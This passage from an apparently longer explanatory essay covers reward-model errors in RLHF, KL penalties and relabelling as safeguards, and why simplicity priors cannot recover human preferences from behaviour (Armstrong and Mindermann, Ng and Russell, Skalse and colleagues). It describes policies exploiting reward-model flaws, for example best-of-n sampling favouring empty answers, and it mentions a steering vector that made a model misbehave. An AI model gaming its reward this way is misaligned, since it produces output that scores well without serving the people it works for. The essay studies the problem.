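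Fresh labels address the neglected answers directly. In the example with empty answers, only about 39 of 1,000 random pairs from the starting model compare an empty answer with a good one. After best-of-100 sampling, 87 per cent of the selected answers are empty. If people compare these with answers from the starting model, about 85 per cent of the pairs will expose the error. Retraining on such pairs gives the reward model data on the kind of answers the policy now produces. However, correcting one bias may produce another that has to be found in the next round.

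Limiting how far a policy drifts from the starting model can help even if nobody has found the reward model's error. Ye and colleagues justify the KL penalty in the usual way, by saying that it keeps the policy near answers for which the reward model's scores are relevant. If 2 per cent of the starting model's answers are empty, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.1 from that model can give empty answers at most 11 per cent of the time. At a divergence of 1 the maximum is 43 per cent, and at 3.9 every answer can be empty.

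Limiting how far a policy can drift from the starting model restricts improvements as well as failures. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't measurably improve real quality at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a KL penalty can fail altogether if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, because a policy can then get a very high score with very little drift. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee for a different measure of drift.

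Of the three safeguards, only new labels can correct the reward model, and they correct only the errors that people notice. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a general-knowledge question may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one. Another round of comparisons would then teach the reward model the same preference.

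## Whether simplicity can reveal what people want

When people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one, their choice alone doesn't show whether they made a mistake or chose what they wanted. Researchers faced a more general form of this problem before anyone trained language models on comparisons, and one of the first remedies they tried was to prefer simple reward functions.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

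Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. A reward function assigns numbers to situations or actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). For example, an engineer who wants a car to drive well could record good drivers and work out which weights on speed, safety and comfort would give their driving the highest possible score.

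Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. The difficulty is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every behaviour is then equally good. To choose among the candidates, they kept rewards below a fixed size and maximised

lead of the observed action over the next best − λ × Σ |R(s)|

where R(s) is the reward in situation s. The first term favours rewards that clearly separate the observed behaviour from the alternatives. The second favours rewards that are zero in most situations. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) compares this second term to regularisation and shows that a larger λ gave a simpler estimate. One of Ng and Russell's test problems had a reward in only one situation, so the preference suited it.

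Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. So does adding a point for each step a walker takes towards home and subtracting a point for each step away, because the total of these points depends only on where the walk starts and ends.

Other ambiguities matter once circumstances change. Suppose we infer from a patient's behaviour that a medicine that works half the time is worth 1 to them on average. Recovery might be worth 2 and failure 0, or recovery 4 and failure −2, or both might be worth 1. If a new version works 90 per cent of the time, its average worth is 1.8, 3.4 or 1, and we can't tell which from the earlier behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. If actions have different consequences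 in a new setting, even unlimited data on behaviour in the old setting may leave the reward in the new one almost unconstrained.

### Planners and rewards

These results assume that the person acts optimally or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. If π is what the person would do in every possible situation, then

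p(R) = π

The learner has to recover p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume it already knows π completely, so further observation cannot help.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first result resembles the no-free-lunch theorem for labels. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore its reward and always produce the same behaviour. So even knowing everything a person would ever do would not rule out any reward function. The paper also gives a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues on regret, the value lost by not acting optimally. Whatever the learner does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

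Consider a man who always takes chocolate when offered chocolate or fruit, even on days when sweet food gives him toothache. A friend might say that he likes chocolate but gives too little weight to later pain. In invented numbers, fruit is worth 1, the taste of chocolate is worth 2, and on bad days the pain costs 4. If he counts later pain at a tenth of its size, chocolate looks worth 1.6 on a bad day, so he takes it, although it is really worth −2. At least four other accounts predict exactly the same choices:

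| Account | Planner | Reward for chocolate and for fruit | What would serve him best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend's | Counts later pain at a tenth | 2 and 1 on good days, −2 and 1 on bad days | Chocolate on good days, fruit on bad days |
| Hard-coded behaviour | Takes chocolate whatever the reward | 0 and 0 | Anything |
| A reward for doing what he did | Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 and 0 | Chocolate every day |
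| A perverse planner | Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 and 0 | Fruit every day |
| The friend's, reversed | Flips the sign of every reward, then plans as in the friend's account | −2 and −1 on good days, 2 and −1 on bad days | Fruit on good days, chocolate on bad days |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate. The question is whether a preference for simplicity can eliminate them.

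### What a simplicity prior can and cannot do

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, K. Anyone who has a pair can obtain the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a short program. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a few bits

The degenerate pairs are also hardly more complex than the behaviour. Given a program for π, a few more lines can hard-code it as a planner, or define a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else:

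K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a few bits

Together, these inequalities imply that every degenerate pair is at most a small constant, c, more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short program, so the friend's account and its reverse differ in complexity by at most c.

These theorems apply to programming languages in which the operations just described are short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a contrived language could break this condition, but it is a mild one because ordinary languages can express "flip the sign" and "pick the largest" in a few lines.

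The theorems still prove less than the paper's title claims. They show that the degenerate pairs rank near the top, but not that the friend's account ranks below them. If c is 100 bits, the friend's account could still be 20 bits shorter than the degenerate pairs, which would make it about a million times more probable under a prior proportional to 2^(−length). This matters less for the reversed pair, since "maximise" and "minimise" have descriptions of about the same length and there is no evident reason why the true pair should be shorter.

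Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they offer three kinds of evidence. First, a full account of a person has to put a number on each bias. For example, experimenters found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Third, philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple theory of rationality without success.

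The variation in judgement is the best of these arguments, because it concerns information that behaviour does not contain. The man would make the same choices if later pain had a disutility of only 0.4 and he counted it in full. Stating the friend's account requires specifying which of the two is true, while stating a degenerate pair does not. Each such detail may take only a few bits, but people have many biases. The failed search is weaker evidence, since few of those philosophers were looking for a short program.

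Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that degenerate pairs remain near the minimum when the measure includes running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would still allow a pair that hard-codes half of the behaviour and rewards the other half.

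Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a broader result that covers every inductive bias. If two rewards produce the same data but make different actions best, any rule for choosing a reward from the data will choose the same one whichever of the two is true, so it fails in at least one case. No rule can therefore be guaranteed to work for every possible reward. The result doesn't settle whether a preference for simplicity would usually be right, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture matters.

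### Three replies

One reply is to collect more kinds of evidence. Jiang and Singh, with Kareem Amin, studied a learner that acts for someone in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever it does worse than that person would have. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity if each resolves some ambiguity that the other does not. They also find that most sources leave similar ambiguities unless the data come from several environments.

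Observing someone in more environments helps narrow down their reward if their planner is already known. It does not solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because they already assume complete information about what the person would do in every situation. Asking the man what he wants only adds more behaviour to interpret. If he says he wishes he ate less chocolate, that supports the friend's account only if we assume his words reflect his wants better than his choices do.

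Evidence about how a person makes decisions internally might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a hand that loses only to one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob is betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want the money and have judged the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites. Reading Alice's decision procedure would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided that the reader knew which variables represented each. Identifying those variables is the hard part in a human brain.

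Another reply is to fix the planner in advance. The usual choice is noisy rationality, which holds that people choose better options more often but sometimes slip:

P(option) ∝ e^(β × value)

With a large β they nearly always choose the best option, and with β = 0 they choose at random. This assumption rules out the degenerate pairs, but it treats every error as random. Suppose the man takes chocolate on 98 bad days out of 100. With β = 1, a learner would infer that chocolate is worth 3.9 more to him than fruit on those days, while according to the friend it is worth 3 less. Observing him for longer would make the learner more certain of its estimate.

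Researchers have tried more realistic planners. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the person's reward and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such choices determine only differences in long-run value between actions. To infer more, one has to make assumptions that restrict what the person's rewards, beliefs or discounting of the future could be. The man might, for instance, believe that the chocolate contains no sugar.

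Some error in the assumed planner is unavoidable. According to Skalse and Abate, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) found that assuming the wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the assumed planner improves. But Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard planners, assuming the wrong discount rate alone can make the inferred reward unreliable.

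The remaining reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann favour, is to state one's assumptions about people openly. They call these assumptions normative because observation cannot supply them. For example, one might assume that people's calm choices are a better guide to what they want than choices made under temptation. People often agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally, from which Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions. Simplicity could then help choose among the pairs that satisfy them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) agrees that methods based on behaviour alone "inevitably rely on strong assumptions" about how rewards produce behaviour.

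### What comparisons leave undetermined

Reward models for language assume that people are noisily rational. The Bradley-Terry model is the formula above for two options with β set to 1, so the planner is fixed before anyone collects comparisons.

If that planner is right, unlimited comparisons between all possible pieces of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can happen, as Skalse and colleagues prove. This result depends on people's choices being noisy. If people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, A's reward is one point higher than B's, but if they always choose A, we learn only that A is better. We cannot tell from a ranking alone whether a safe, middling answer is better than a gamble between the best answer and the worst.

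Developers usually compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores does not change any predicted choice. It also does not change which answers a policy learns to give, because training compares answers within a prompt. But because these constants are arbitrary, an average score of 3 on medical questions and 5 on recipes is no evidence that the recipe answers are better.

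The assumption about noise matters more. Suppose people are consistent about spelling (β = 2) and much less so about medical accuracy (β = 0.5). If a difference in spelling and a difference in accuracy are each worth one point to them, the reward model would score the first at 2 points and the second at 0.5. A policy trained on these scores would give spelling four times as much weight as accuracy, although people care equally about both differences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reviews methods that adjust β to the type of feedback or the judge's expertise. It objects that adjusting β for every judgment made in a situation where people tend to be biased also discounts the judges who avoided the bias.

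No amount of data can separate a consistent bias from a preference in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people choose according to u + b, where u is what an answer is really worth to them and b is the extra appeal of a confident tone. The comparisons determine only the sum. If people choose the confident wrong answer 62 per cent of the time, its u + b is about half a point higher than the other answer's. It might be worth half a point more to them, with no bias, or one point less, with a bias of 1.5 points. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar equivalence, in which a biased user in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with different rewards.

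We can infer b from questions with known answers if we assume that people want correct answers. To apply the same correction to questions whose answers nobody can check, we must also assume that the bias is equally strong there. Each assumption is either normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense or depends on one that is.

### Whether human preferences are simple

Even with the right planner, a preference for simple rewards helps only if people's preferences are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that they are, and cite Marvin Minsky, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among those who have argued that human values are complex. Preferences also depend on context, which adds to the difficulty. A good bedtime story and a good answer about a drug dose have few standards in common, and the right answer about the dose depends on who is asking.

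Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that a reward function is usually much shorter than the behaviour. This is true of tasks like winning a game, but that is little evidence that a reward function for everything a person cares about would also be short.

A better case for simplicity starts from a model that has already learned from human text. In general,

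K(values) ≤ K(model) + K(values, given the model) + a few bits

The two sides may both be right, since they measure description length in different languages. Human values could take a billion bits to describe from scratch but only a thousand for someone who already has the model, even if the model itself takes a trillion. Human writing is full of remarks about what people want and when they act against their own interests, so a model trained on it may have picked up many of the assumptions that people share.

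Carlsmith calculates that about 13 bits are enough to pick out one of 10,000 concepts, so such a description might be short. The fine-tuning experiments of Soligo, Turner and colleagues provide some evidence for this, because a single steering vector was enough to make a model misbehave in many domains. A crude distinction between good and bad conduct may therefore have a short description in a pretrained model. Nobody has shown that the same is true of anything as detailed as human values.

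Pretraining would not overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, because the degenerate pairs would still be close to the simplest pair that fits. But it could undermine their conjecture by making the reasonable pair nearly as short to describe. Which pair is simplest would then depend on a few bits, too small a difference to rely on without measuring it.

The two views lead to different predictions about simple reward models. If values are complex even for a pretrained model, a simple reward model should predict ordinary comparisons well but miss considerations that seldom decide them, and each new domain should need its own labels. If values have a short description in the pretrained model, a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons from one domain should also work in others, and better pretraining should help more than extra labels.

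The evidence is mixed. Differences among the three Skywork reward models suggest that the starting model matters. But elaborate style still misled the 70-billion-parameter reward model, so extensive pretraining did not ensure that its comparisons reflected quality.

Even if a pretrained model has an accurate concept of what people want, it probably also has one of what people tend to choose, and comparisons fit the second concept better because they include people's mistakes. Suppose the first concept takes 1,000 fewer bits to pick out, but predicts 72 per cent of people's choices while the second predicts 75 per cent. In Marty and colleagues' formula, the second saves about 0.044 bits per comparison, so its total in bits is lower after about 23,000 comparisons. More comparisons of the same kind would then favour the wrong concept even more.
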